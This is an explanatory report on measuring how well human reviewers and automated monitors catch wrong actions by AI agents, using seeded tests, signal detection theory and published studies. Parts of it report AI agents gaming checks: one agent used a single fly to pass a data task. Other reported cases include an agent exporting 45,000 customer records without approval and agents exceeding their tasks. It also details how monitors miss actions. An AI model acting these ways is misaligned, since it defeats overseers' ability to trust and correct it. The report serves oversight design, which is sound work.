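The 2% limit is needed because reviewers could easily meet the 80% target by rejecting every claim. About 198 of the held claims each day are valid, so even at 2% the retailer turns away about four honest customers a day. Measuring wrongful refusals takes fairly little work, since the second team only has to recheck the claims that reviewers refused.

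Measuring the 80% is harder, because reviewers' test score only approximates how well they perform in general. Suppose testers plant 50 wrong claims among the real ones in a seeded test. A team whose true hit rate is exactly 80% would catch 40 or more of them 58% of the time, but a team at 70% would do so 8% of the time. To be confident that the true rate is above 80%, the retailer should require at least 45 catches, which a team at exactly 80% would reach only 5% of the time.

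Good teams can also fail a mark this strict. A team with a true hit rate of 90% would fall short of 45 about 38% of the time. With 100 planted claims, the retailer could lower the mark to 87% and keep the same protection against weak teams, while the team with the 90% hit rate would fail only 12% of the time.

An overall score can also hide a complete failure on one kind of claim. If five of the 50 planted claims involve altered receipts, reviewers could miss all five and still reach 45. The retailer should therefore set a minimum score for each kind of wrong claim it considers serious, and plant enough of each to test whether reviewers meet that minimum.

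The retailer needs to write all this down before the test, because a manager who has just seen a score of 41 will find it easy to decide that 41 is good enough. For the same reason, the person accountable for the losses should set the pass mark, not the person who manages the reviewers. The document should also state what happens after a fail, such as requiring the agent to hold more kinds of claim until the reviewers or the monitor pass a new test.

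### What law, standards and guidance contribute

The numbers above come from the retailer's own losses and tolerance. Laws and standards help more with deciding who should oversee an agent, what powers they need and what records to keep.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, either builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out. Both kinds must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt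 and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg adds that the overseer must be able to intervene, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An amendment in July 2026 left this wording unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. Wang notes that deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs, but remain free to organise their own staff and resources.

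An assessor can check much of Article 26 from documents such as training records, job descriptions and access rights, but it is harder to check whether people can "effectively" oversee a system. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a hit rate or a maximum time to stop the system, and Lauber-Rönsberg lists the conditions for sufficiently effective oversight as an open question. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a deployer could send every action to a reviewer and satisfy the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose.

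These duties do not apply yet because the July amendment, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Older guides, including Kaptein and colleagues' March 2026 paper, still give the August 2026 date.

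According to the National Law Review, Annex III includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An ordinary refund agent probably falls outside it, although an agent that decided which customers could pay by instalments might be covered. The Act aims to protect people's health, safety and rights, so even where it applies, a retailer that wants to avoid paying refunds it does not owe has to set that goal itself.

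Technical standards may eventually define effective oversight in more detail. Under the Act, a high-risk system is presumed to comply if it conforms to a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU publishes in its Official Journal. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and were still developing the rest.

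Deployers can also turn to three voluntary sources. The first, ISO/IEC 42001, is a 2023 standard for managing AI across an organisation. According to Bandara and colleagues, it covers an inventory of AI systems, risk assessment, controls, objectives and performance evaluation, and an outside body can certify that an organisation meets it. The standard therefore requires an organisation to set objectives and evaluate them, which is useful to a retailer that does neither, but a certificate does not show that the objectives were demanding.

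NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Wang reports that organisations adapt the framework to their own requirements, resources and tolerance for risk. NIST released it in January 2023, before most companies used agents. Cheng, Cheng and Siu observe in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) that neither this framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes how to govern an agent's growing autonomy while the agent runs.

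Singapore's IMDA framework deals with agents directly. Its advice on approval points is the most useful of the three for filling in the "control" column, but the retailer still has to choose which payments to hold.

None of the three appears to set a numerical pass mark. A common pass mark would make little sense, because missing one wrong refund in five costs this retailer $7,300 a year on held claims, while the same miss rate for wrong drug doses could kill people. If the retailer kept records, it can use the number of wrong refunds its staff paid before it had an agent as its own point of comparison.

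### The Dagstuhl template

To find out why reviewers miss the pass mark, the retailer needs a description of how the oversight should work. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for writing one, which they developed from a week-long seminar in 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The template separates the AI system's task from the oversight of that task, and describes the oversight as a repeating process. The table lists the template's twelve fields, with entries the retailer might write for the reviewers of held claims.

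| Field | What to record | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| **The task:** goals and risks | Intended results, possible harm, measurable outcomes | Pay valid claims quickly; wrong payments and wrongful refusals |
| AI system | Components, inputs and outputs, autonomy, known failures | Pays 1,800 refunds a day alone and holds 200; poor at spotting altered receipts |
| People | Skills, authority, duties and intentions of users and those affected | Customers who claim; service staff who can reopen a case |
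| Organisation | Reporting lines, rules, constraints | Refund policy; customer service manager |
| **The oversight:** purpose and risks | Goals, outcomes, harm the oversight itself may cause | Reject wrong claims; may refuse honest customers |
| Technology (optional) | Alerts, dashboards and logs, and how they fail | Review screen with receipt and purchase history; history may be out of date |
| Personnel | Abilities, authority, responsibilities, intentions | Trained reviewers who may reject any held claim |
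| Organisation | Team structure, procedures, reporting, limits on resources | Reviewers report suspicious patterns to the fraud manager |
| **The process:** monitor | Signals, how to interpret them, how often to look | Every held claim, on arrival |
| Assess risk | How overseers judge a problem's likelihood and severity | Compare the claim with the order and earlier claims |
| Decide | Fixed rules or judgment, and a record of reasons | Reject if no purchase matches; note the reason |
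| Intervene | Available actions and their timing | Approve, reject, or ask the manager to halt the agent |

An organisation fills in the oversight and process fields separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight, and may skip whatever does not apply. At the retailer, the manager who rewrites the rules for holding claims would have separate entries, with monthly totals as the signal and a rule change as the intervention.

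The template has no separate field for a pass mark. A pass mark would fit most naturally among the outcomes of the oversight, where Gaube and colleagues give "reduced error rates" as an example but do not say how large the reduction should be. A deployer could therefore complete all twelve fields without making a claim that a test could prove false.

The template draws on conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues' *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which two of its authors presented at the seminar. Langer and colleagues summarise these conditions as enough control over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, and fitting intentions for the role. Sterz and colleagues argue that meeting them is equivalent to being morally responsible and having fitting intentions. If they are right, a retailer cannot fairly blame a reviewer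 for a wrong refund when the review screen left out the evidence. The seminar's summary adds self-control, which a tired reviewer may lack.

Gaube and colleagues turn these ideas into more practical preconditions. To notice a problem, overseers must have the right information, detect the relevant signs in it and interpret them correctly. To act on it, they must have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene. They also need a suitable intervention whose drawbacks are acceptable.

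Suppose reviewers approve most of the planted claims with altered receipts. The screen may show the receipt too small to read, or reviewers may not look at it closely, or they may mistake the alteration for a bad scan. They may also notice the alteration and approve the claim anyway, because rejecting it means filling in a long form and their manager rewards speed. The hit rate would be the same in all four cases, but a bigger image would help only in the first. The retailer could interview the reviewers after the test to find out which problem it has.

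The choice of goal also affects the pass mark. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person finds wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and system together do better than either would alone. The retailer's 80% mark is for error detection, and reviewers could meet it without achieving synergy if they also refused too many honest customers.

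To try out the template, teams of the paper's co-authors filled it in for their fields of expertise, which were hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and the reading of head scans. They deliberately left differences in the level of detail and the layers covered to show that users can adapt the template. The exercise uncovered problems. In the hiring case, for example, writing down the roles showed that two official overseers might each rely on the other to act.

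This is evidence that experts can complete the template and learn something from it. The teams did not test any overseers or compare organisations that used the template with organisations that didn't. Some entries are also too vague to test. In the hiring case, technicians watch for measurements "critically out of bounds", but the entry gives no bounds, and all overseers intervene at their own discretion. The air traffic case has something close to a pass mark, since a changed system often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it.

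Langer and colleagues suggest evaluating oversight by measuring whether overseers detect and override wrong outputs, whether they follow the oversight protocol, and how well the whole arrangement performs over the long term. For the retailer, that would mean counting the planted claims reviewers catch, auditing the records of their decisions, and tracking its losses and wrongful refusals from year to year.

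### How far published frameworks have themselves been tested

Some deployers will prefer a published framework to writing their own. Such a framework may have little evidence to support it, as three from 2026 show.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu's Three-Pillar framework is based on transparency, accountability and trustworthiness, and lets an agent act more independently as it proves reliable. "Hard" rules force the software to block an action or refer it to a person, while "soft" rules only raise a warning. One sample rule refers payments above a threshold to a person. This rule would only partly suit the retailer, because a $200 threshold would let through a series of wrong $50 refunds.

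The paper illustrates the framework with an agent that answers customer email. The agent's activity records from October 2025 show it pausing for approval after drafting a message, so the approval step ran at least once. Cheng and colleagues state that they have not validated the framework in production or by comparison with alternatives. For a deployer, the framework is therefore at the lowest of the five levels of evidence, "exists on paper". It gives no figure for how reliable an agent must be before it is given more freedom, so a deployer would have to set one before testing that part.

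The framework of Kaptein and colleagues is more exact. Before each step, software applies a set of rules to the agent's identity, its actions so far, the action it proposes and the shared state of the organisation's other agents. Each rule returns a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the action would violate that rule. The software combines these numbers π₁ to πₙ into the probability that the action violates at least one rule:

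v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Depending on the result, it allows the action, pauses it for a correction or a person's approval, or blocks it. The organisation sets a budget, B, for the expected number of violations over a period and adjusts the thresholds to stay within it. For the retailer, B could be the number of wrong refunds it will tolerate in a year.

The formula can produce a high score from many weak suspicions. If ten rules each return 5%, the combined score is 40%, and the software might block an action that no single rule would have stopped. The calculation is also correct only if the rules are independent. Two rules triggered by the same missing receipt would count it twice.

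A larger problem is that nobody has yet shown that the numbers are real probabilities. If they were, about 70% of the actions that a rule scores at 0.7 would turn out to be violations. In the paper's reference implementation, which comes from Kyvvu, a company where two of the three authors work, the scores express only how serious a concern is. The retailer could not add such scores up and compare the total with B. Turning them into probabilities would take a set of past agent runs in which people had marked the violations, and Kaptein and colleagues say no such set exists at the necessary scale.

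The paper reports no experiments and calls empirical validation the most immediate need. An assessor could examine the design for soundness, but has no results to show that it works. The paper sensibly recommends starting by running new rules in a mode that only records what they would have done, then comparing the results with a representative sample of the agent's actions before letting the rules block anything.

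Bandara and colleagues went further and ran their software. On 6 April 2026 it checked eight connected services in one company's workspace, including cloud storage, staff logins and the logs of its AI systems. It scored the company 61 out of 100 for compliance. Besides the unregistered classifier, it found a publicly accessible, unencrypted storage area and personal data in the AI logs. The team calls this a live run on a representative company, though the name Acme Financial Services and file names such as "acme-dev-scratch" suggest a demonstration set-up.

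The run is evidence that the software can find faults in settings and logs on a given day. An auditor would treat it mostly as evidence of how the company's controls are designed, with a little evidence from the logs of how they operate. It is weaker evidence than a staged failure would provide, because nobody checked whether a person would notice and stop a wrong action. The software reported a result under Article 14, which covers human oversight, but the serious fault it recorded there was personal data in the logs.

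The results also contain an inconsistency. The critical faults listed for each service add up to five, but the total given is four, and the written summary leaves out the one in the company's code repository. Bandara and colleagues also treat a forecast as confirmation that their software can make accurate predictions. The software projected that the score would rise to 84 once the company fixed the four critical faults, but they report no later scan to check this against.

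They present the discovery of the classifier as direct evidence that the software finds unregistered AI, but that is one system, and the run could not show how many others the software missed. To measure that, the company could set up, say, 20 unregistered models and agents in different parts of its network and count how many the software finds.

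## Testing whether reviewers and monitors notice wrong actions

Setting up 20 unregistered agents and counting how many the software finds is a seeded test. The retailer can test its reviewers the same way, by planting wrong claims among the real ones and counting how many they reject. It can't learn this from its ordinary records, which show the wrong claims that reviewers rejected but not the ones they approved by mistake. In a policy brief written while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Walter (2023) argued that organisations should use human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the specific case. A seeded test can supply part of that proof.

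### The airport model

Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way with threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report the threat, the software shows a message that it was fictitious, and the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. If the screener lets the bag through, the software records a miss. Airports usually add these images to between 1% and 4% of bags.

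*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scores on the added images reflect how well screeners find real weapons. It compared almost 1.2 million results, collected from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, with 1,184 covert tests. In these tests, auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the added images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

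But the scores overstated how well screeners performed. Screeners found 79% of the real items, while their average score on the added images reached about 90% towards the end of the four years. One reason may be that the added images are not very realistic. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of such images looked artificial. Screeners may also have learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of them every year, but scores still rose, and the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from skill rather than familiarity.

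The airport's system also couldn't measure false alarms. Many of the bags that screeners rejected contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray, so rejecting a bag with no added image was not necessarily a mistake. The retailer avoids this problem by having its second team recheck the refused claims.

### Planting wrong claims at the retailer

The retailer first chooses wrong claims that resemble real failures. It can start with its own complaints, disputed payments and past fraud cases, then use reports of failures elsewhere to add kinds it hasn't yet seen. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts real incidents by how they went wrong, including errors that nobody noticed before the agent built further steps on them. In one incident, a financial firm's agent received a request for 45,000 customer records and exported them with no approval step. Giving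 reviewers wrong claims to catch would not have revealed that weakness, because no reviewer was involved, so the retailer needs separate tests for payments its agent makes without review.

Each planted claim should contain evidence of fraud that a careful reviewer could find on the screen. If the only evidence is in a database that reviewers cannot open, the test measures whether the screen shows enough information rather than whether reviewers notice what it shows. That may be worth knowing, but the retailer should score it separately.

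Next, the retailer puts the claims in the normal queue. If it spreads 60 of them over two weeks, they make up about 2% of the 2,800 claims reviewers see, which is within the range airports use. The claims should arrive at random times, including evenings and weekends, with the kind of summary the agent writes for real ones. The retailer can tell reviewers that it runs such tests, as the airport did, without telling them when the tests happen or which claims are tests.

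The organisation must also make sure that mistakenly approving a planted claim has no effect. It can assign the planted claims to invented customers whom the payment software will not pay. The software should block the payment only after the reviewer decides, so that planted claims look the same on screen as real ones. Staff should test the block with one claim before planting the rest. Afterwards, they should remove the invented claims from the accounts, the fraud records and any data used to adjust the agent.

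Counting every rejected planted claim as a hit can overstate the hit rate, because reviewers may reject a wrong claim without noticing the fault. If they reject 5% of valid claims, they would reject about three of the 60 planted ones even if they noticed nothing. Reviewers should therefore record a reason for each rejection, and the retailer should count a hit only if the reason matches the fault.

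To learn more about false alarms, the retailer can also plant valid claims that look odd, such as one from a customer who really did buy the same kettle three times. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, similarly recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors in written work, so that people can't earn full marks just by being suspicious.

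### What 60 planted claims can show

Suppose the reviewers reject 45 of the 60 planted claims, with these results for each kind:

| Kind of wrong claim | Planted | Rejected | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt altered to show a higher price | 15 | 6 | 40% | 20% to 64% |
| Item the customer never bought | 15 | 14 | 93% | 70% to 99% |
| Second refund for the same item | 15 | 13 | 87% | 62% to 96% |
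| Several accounts claiming to one bank card | 15 | 12 | 80% | 55% to 93% |
| All | 60 | 45 | 75% | 63% to 84% |

The interval shows which true hit rates are reasonably compatible with the score. For the whole test it runs from about 63% to 84%. That range includes the retailer's target of 80%, so the test hasn't shown whether reviewers meet it. A team with a true hit rate of 80% would score 45 or lower about one time in five.

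The retailer decided in advance, however, that the team would need 54 rejections out of 60 to pass, so 45 is a clear fail.

The total understates the problem with altered receipts. Fifteen claims is a small sample, but even the top of the interval is well below 80%. A team that caught 80% of altered receipts would do this badly less than once in a thousand tests. Fixing this weakness alone could bring the total close to the target.

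These results measure the team's performance but are weak evidence about individuals, since four reviewers sharing the 60 claims would each see about 15. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needs roughly 100 added images per screener to distinguish better screeners from worse ones even moderately well. They recommend a higher standard of reliability for decisions that affect the screener, such as compulsory retraining, and meeting it took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the half-year. An older study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, also recommends pooling results and using a large, representative library of threats. A retailer that disciplined a reviewer for missing five of 15 claims would be acting mostly on chance.

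Other deployers need much higher hit rates. Suppose a hospital wants to show with 95% confidence that its reviewers miss fewer than 5% of an agent's wrong drug doses. If they missed exactly 5%, the chance that they would catch all of n planted errors is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. The hospital needs about 60 planted errors with no misses, or 93 if it allows one miss. Reviewers who miss only 2% would still fail the no-miss test about 70% of the time.

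False alarms are easier to measure because reviewers see so many valid claims, about 2,770 in two weeks. If they refuse 5% of these, the 95% interval is about 4% to 6%, which is clearly above the retailer's limit of 2%.

A rate of 5% may sound low, but nearly all claims are valid. Of the 200 real claims each day, two are wrong, and reviewers catch 1.5 of these on average. They also refuse 5% of the other 198, which is 9.9 claims. The share of their refusals that are correct is

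1.5 / (1.5 + 9.9) ≈ 13%

Seven out of eight customers whom reviewers turn away are honest. Reviewers could easily conclude from their overturned decisions that they are too suspicious, and start approving more customers.

### Why stricter reviewers are not necessarily better

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two reasons why a reviewer may catch more wrong claims. The reviewer may be better at telling wrong claims from valid ones, or may simply need less evidence before rejecting one. The ability to tell them apart is called sensitivity, written d′. The amount of evidence that the reviewer requires is called the criterion, written c. In the standard version,

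d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A lower c means that the reviewer rejects more readily. For the retailer's team, z(75%) is 0.67 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.3 and c about 0.5.

If the manager tells the reviewers to be stricter or more lenient, c changes but d′ stays the same. The model then predicts that stricter reviewers will catch more wrong actions but also flag more correct ones, and that more lenient reviewers will do less of both.

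| Instruction to reviewers | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Wrong claims caught per day | Valid claims refused per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject only if nearly certain | 60% | 2% | 1.2 | 4 |
| As tested | 75% | 5% | 1.5 | 10 |
| Reject if in doubt | 90% | 15% | 1.8 | 30 |

None of these meets both of the retailer's targets, 80% and 2%, which together require a d′ of about 2.9. No instruction about strictness would enable the team to meet them, so the retailer has to make wrong claims easier to recognise, for instance by showing a sharper image of the receipt or putting the original sale price beside it.

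The table also shows that moving from the tested level to "reject if in doubt" stops another 0.3 wrong refunds a day, worth $15, but turns away 20 more honest customers. The change saves the retailer money only if turning away an honest customer costs it less than about 76 cents. The same change would probably be right for a hospital checking drug doses, where a false alarm takes a pharmacist a few minutes to resolve and a miss could kill a patient.

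The theory assumes that the evidence in valid and wrong claims forms two bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of real claims. It also can't handle perfect scores, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit to the score and one claim to the total, so 15 out of 15 becomes 15.5 out of 16.

### Experiments with people who supervise agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares people who approve each command from Claude Code, an agent for writing and running software, with a monitor that does so automatically. During a session, the test replaced one routine permission request with a dangerous command. Hyrax, a software site, reports that 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) stopped the command, while the monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People also caught fewer as sessions grew longer.

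Anthropic had a reason to publish this comparison, since it was making the monitor the default. Paid testers may also worry less about damage than developers working on their own code. But the gap is probably too large for either point to explain fully.

Anthropic's records of ordinary use also show a high approval rate, with users approving 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high rate is not a failure in itself. Still, if people reject 3% of ordinary requests and 13.6% of dangerous ones, their d′ is only about 0.8. This estimate is rough, because the two figures come from different groups and people may reject a command for reasons other than danger. Even so, it suggests that these reviewers were poor at telling dangerous commands from ordinary ones, as well as too willing to approve.

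Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual commands. Users may also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, rather than because the plans are dangerous. A deployer could test this inference by planting faults in plans as well as in commands.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people miss errors. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks provided but had a hidden defect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

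Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 usable cases, or 39%. In 65 cases they went beyond the required checks, but only 35 of these produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in five of those participants misread it. One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not expose this. A participant had to try a charge with an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero, or find the fault by reading the code.

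Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix it and rated their confidence, they gave a rating of four or five out of five. A retailer that asks reviewers how sure they are would therefore learn little about what they miss. The time participants spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

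Participants fixed 28% of defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. One participant said that failing a task had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice could explain part of the rise, but the rise is still a good reason not to warn reviewers just before a test. If a deployer wants to improve its reviewers' performance as well as measure it, showing them what they missed may be useful training.

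In this laboratory study, mostly young adults did short tasks, and experience with AI agents had no clear effect. Programming skill did matter. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although those groups had only seven and six people. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often people wrongly changed correct code, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

People also supervise agents in scientific work, where errors occur without being planted. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed a person and a team of agents through three real experiments. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. Agents caught many of the rest through code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. These counts come from records of who introduced and who caught each error, so they appear to omit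 errors that nobody caught, in which case the true shares are lower.

### What fieldwork adds to the hit rates

Passi and Singh did fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists build repeatable tasks to test whether agents can analyse data acceptably. They describe three kinds of oversight: steering an agent with instructions and limits before it starts, monitoring it while it works, and auditing what it did afterwards.

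In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance that fly's speed was close to the group's, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

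The refund agent could similarly pay a valid claim without opening the receipt. A reviewer who looked only at the payment would find nothing wrong, but the agent would pay a false claim just as readily. The retailer should therefore include some test cases in which the agent reaches the right result in an unacceptable way, and decide beforehand whether it expects reviewers to notice.

Auditing every step is rarely practical, though. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The laboratory's lead researcher relied on a much simpler check, a graph of a walking fly's left and right legs. The legs should alternate, and if they don't, the analysis has gone wrong. But even a useful signal can miss errors. If one programming language counts from zero and another from one, the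 mismatch can shift every label by a single video frame and leave the graph looking normal.

In their debates about steering, the laboratory's scientists worried that very detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into a task and make the agent look more capable than it was. The same problem can arise in seeded tests. If a manager reminds reviewers about altered receipts on the morning of the test, the result reflects the reminder rather than how well reviewers usually notice such receipts.

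Passi and Singh do not count how often scientists caught errors, so their study can suggest what to test but not what hit rate to expect. Interviews have the same limit, including those with 17 experienced developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026). That study found that much of the developers' oversight happens before the agent acts, when they set limits and plan the work with it. A seeded test of approvals does not count the errors that this preparation prevents.

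People may disagree about what counts as an error in real work. For *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 data analyses by agents, with three reviewers for each analysis. They agreed only weakly on whether an analysis contained a major error, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Planted errors avoid this problem because the tester knows the answer in advance. The retailer still faces it when the second team rechecks real claims, so two people should judge the doubtful claims separately.

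### Evidence from an older kind of decision aid

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment, but with software that only gave advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

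Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The AI influenced these participants' choices but did not determine them. They chose the applicant whom the AI rated higher only slightly more than half the time, even when the ratings differed widely, and they would mostly have earned more by always following the AI. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

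The unfairness in the experiment appeared only in the pattern across thousands of choices. No single choice was known to be wrong, so the experiment does not give a hit rate that the retailer could compare with its own. If the retailer worries that its agent holds more claims from some groups of customers than from others, somebody has to compare the groups, because planting single claims will not reveal the difference.

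### Testing the monitors

The same measures work for monitors, which are easier to test than reviewers. Fatigue and suspicion of a test do not affect a monitor's results, so the retailer can run thousands of wrong payments through a copy of the monitor overnight. The retailer should also plant a few in the live system, because a monitor that works well as a copy will still miss wrong payments if the live version is not connected to the payment records.

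False alarms matter even more for monitors than for reviewers. The agent automatically pays 1,800 refunds a day, nine of them wrong. A monitor that meets the 80% target flags about seven of these. If it also flags 5% of the valid refunds, staff receive about 90 false alerts a day, and only one alert in 13 is real. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, they would receive about seven false alerts a day, and half of all alerts would be real.

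A false-alarm rate of 0.4% is achievable for some tasks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the monitor that the company later compared with human reviewers, and gu-log (2026) summarises its test results. The first of the monitor's two stages, used alone, wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 commands from real use. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its task. Human reviewers face the same trade-off, although here the second stage removed so many false alarms that d′ improved. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

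A monitor can also catch nearly every wrong action and still be of little use, because it rejects too many correct ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five AI models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and there was always a review available that showed the violation. The models caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations on average, but they also rejected 39% of the correct ones.

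Chen and colleagues then attached an account of how carefully the recommending AI had supposedly checked its work. This made the monitors more suspicious, although the researchers had expected that it might make them too trusting. With a detailed account, the false-alarm rate rose to 60% on average, and in the worst model from 58% to more than 95%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but d′ hardly changed, so the monitors had only become stricter. The two Claude models changed much less than the other three models.

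Many of the false alarms came from how the evidence was presented. Many reviews didn't show which restaurant they described, and adding the name reduced false alarms by between 21 and 32 points in the three worst models. The retailer therefore has reason to measure both rates again after even a small change to what the monitor reads, such as adding the agent's explanation to each payment. It should not rely on the monitor's stated confidence to tell correct alerts from false ones. The worst model reported an average confidence of 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 95 when it rightly accepted one.

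The test was less informative about misses because the evidence was always visible. Chen and colleagues say that errors with hidden evidence need a separate test.

### When reviewers and monitors miss the same claims

Suppose the retailer also runs a monitor on the 200 held claims, and rejects a claim if either the monitor or a reviewer objects. The monitor misses 20% of wrong claims and reviewers miss 25%. The retailer might hope that only 5% get past both, since 20% of 25% is 5%. But that is true only if the two sets of misses are unrelated. In general,

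share that both miss = share the monitor misses × share of those that reviewers also miss

If the monitor misses exactly the claims that reviewers find hardest, the last figure could be 100%. Reviewers would then catch none of the wrong claims that the monitor missed, and 20% of wrong claims would get past both. In a test with 60 planted claims, that would be 12 missed claims instead of three. The retailer can measure this overlap by giving the same claims to both, recording each decision separately, and counting the wrong claims that both miss.

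Two reviewers will almost certainly miss some of the same errors, because some errors are hard for everybody. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the easiest hidden defect 75% of the time and the hardest 8% of the time. If half of the wrong claims are as easy to catch as the first defect and half are as hard as the second, one reviewer catches about 42% of them. Two reviewers catch 55%, because both have trouble with the hard half. They would catch 66% if their misses were unrelated.

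A second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence than the first. In the X-ray experiments, the agents read code and logs while the person judged whether the results were physically plausible. At the retailer, the monitor could look for one bank card used on many accounts, and reviewers could concentrate on the receipt. If both read only the agent's summary of the claim, a mistake in the summary would mislead both. Several participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study asked the agent that wrote the code to test it too, which has the same weakness.

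It also helps if reviewers decide before they see the monitor's opinion, because a reviewer who knows that the monitor has cleared a claim may not look for long. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments improves accuracy. But false alarms can still add up. If the monitor and the reviewers each independently object to 5% of valid claims, and the retailer refuses every claim that either objects to, it will refuse almost 10% of valid claims. It may prefer to send disagreements to a third person.

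### Whether planted cases resemble real ones

A fair objection to seeded tests is that planted cases are easier or stranger than real ones. The airport study and the results for Anthropic's monitor both support this. According to gu-log, the monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented examples of an agent leaking data, and three times that share of 52 real wrong actions. The real actions were of a different kind, though, so realism may not be the only reason for the gap.

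Results can vary even more when someone else chooses the cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* describes an outside test of the same monitor on 128 system maintenance scenarios that varied in how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. The monitor missed 81% of the actions the testers considered wrong and blocked 20% of the acceptable ones. Another AI model decided which actions were wrong, with some human checking, and what counts as wrong is debatable when the instructions are vague. But a deployer that had read only the 5.7% figure would not have known that its own tasks might give such a different result.

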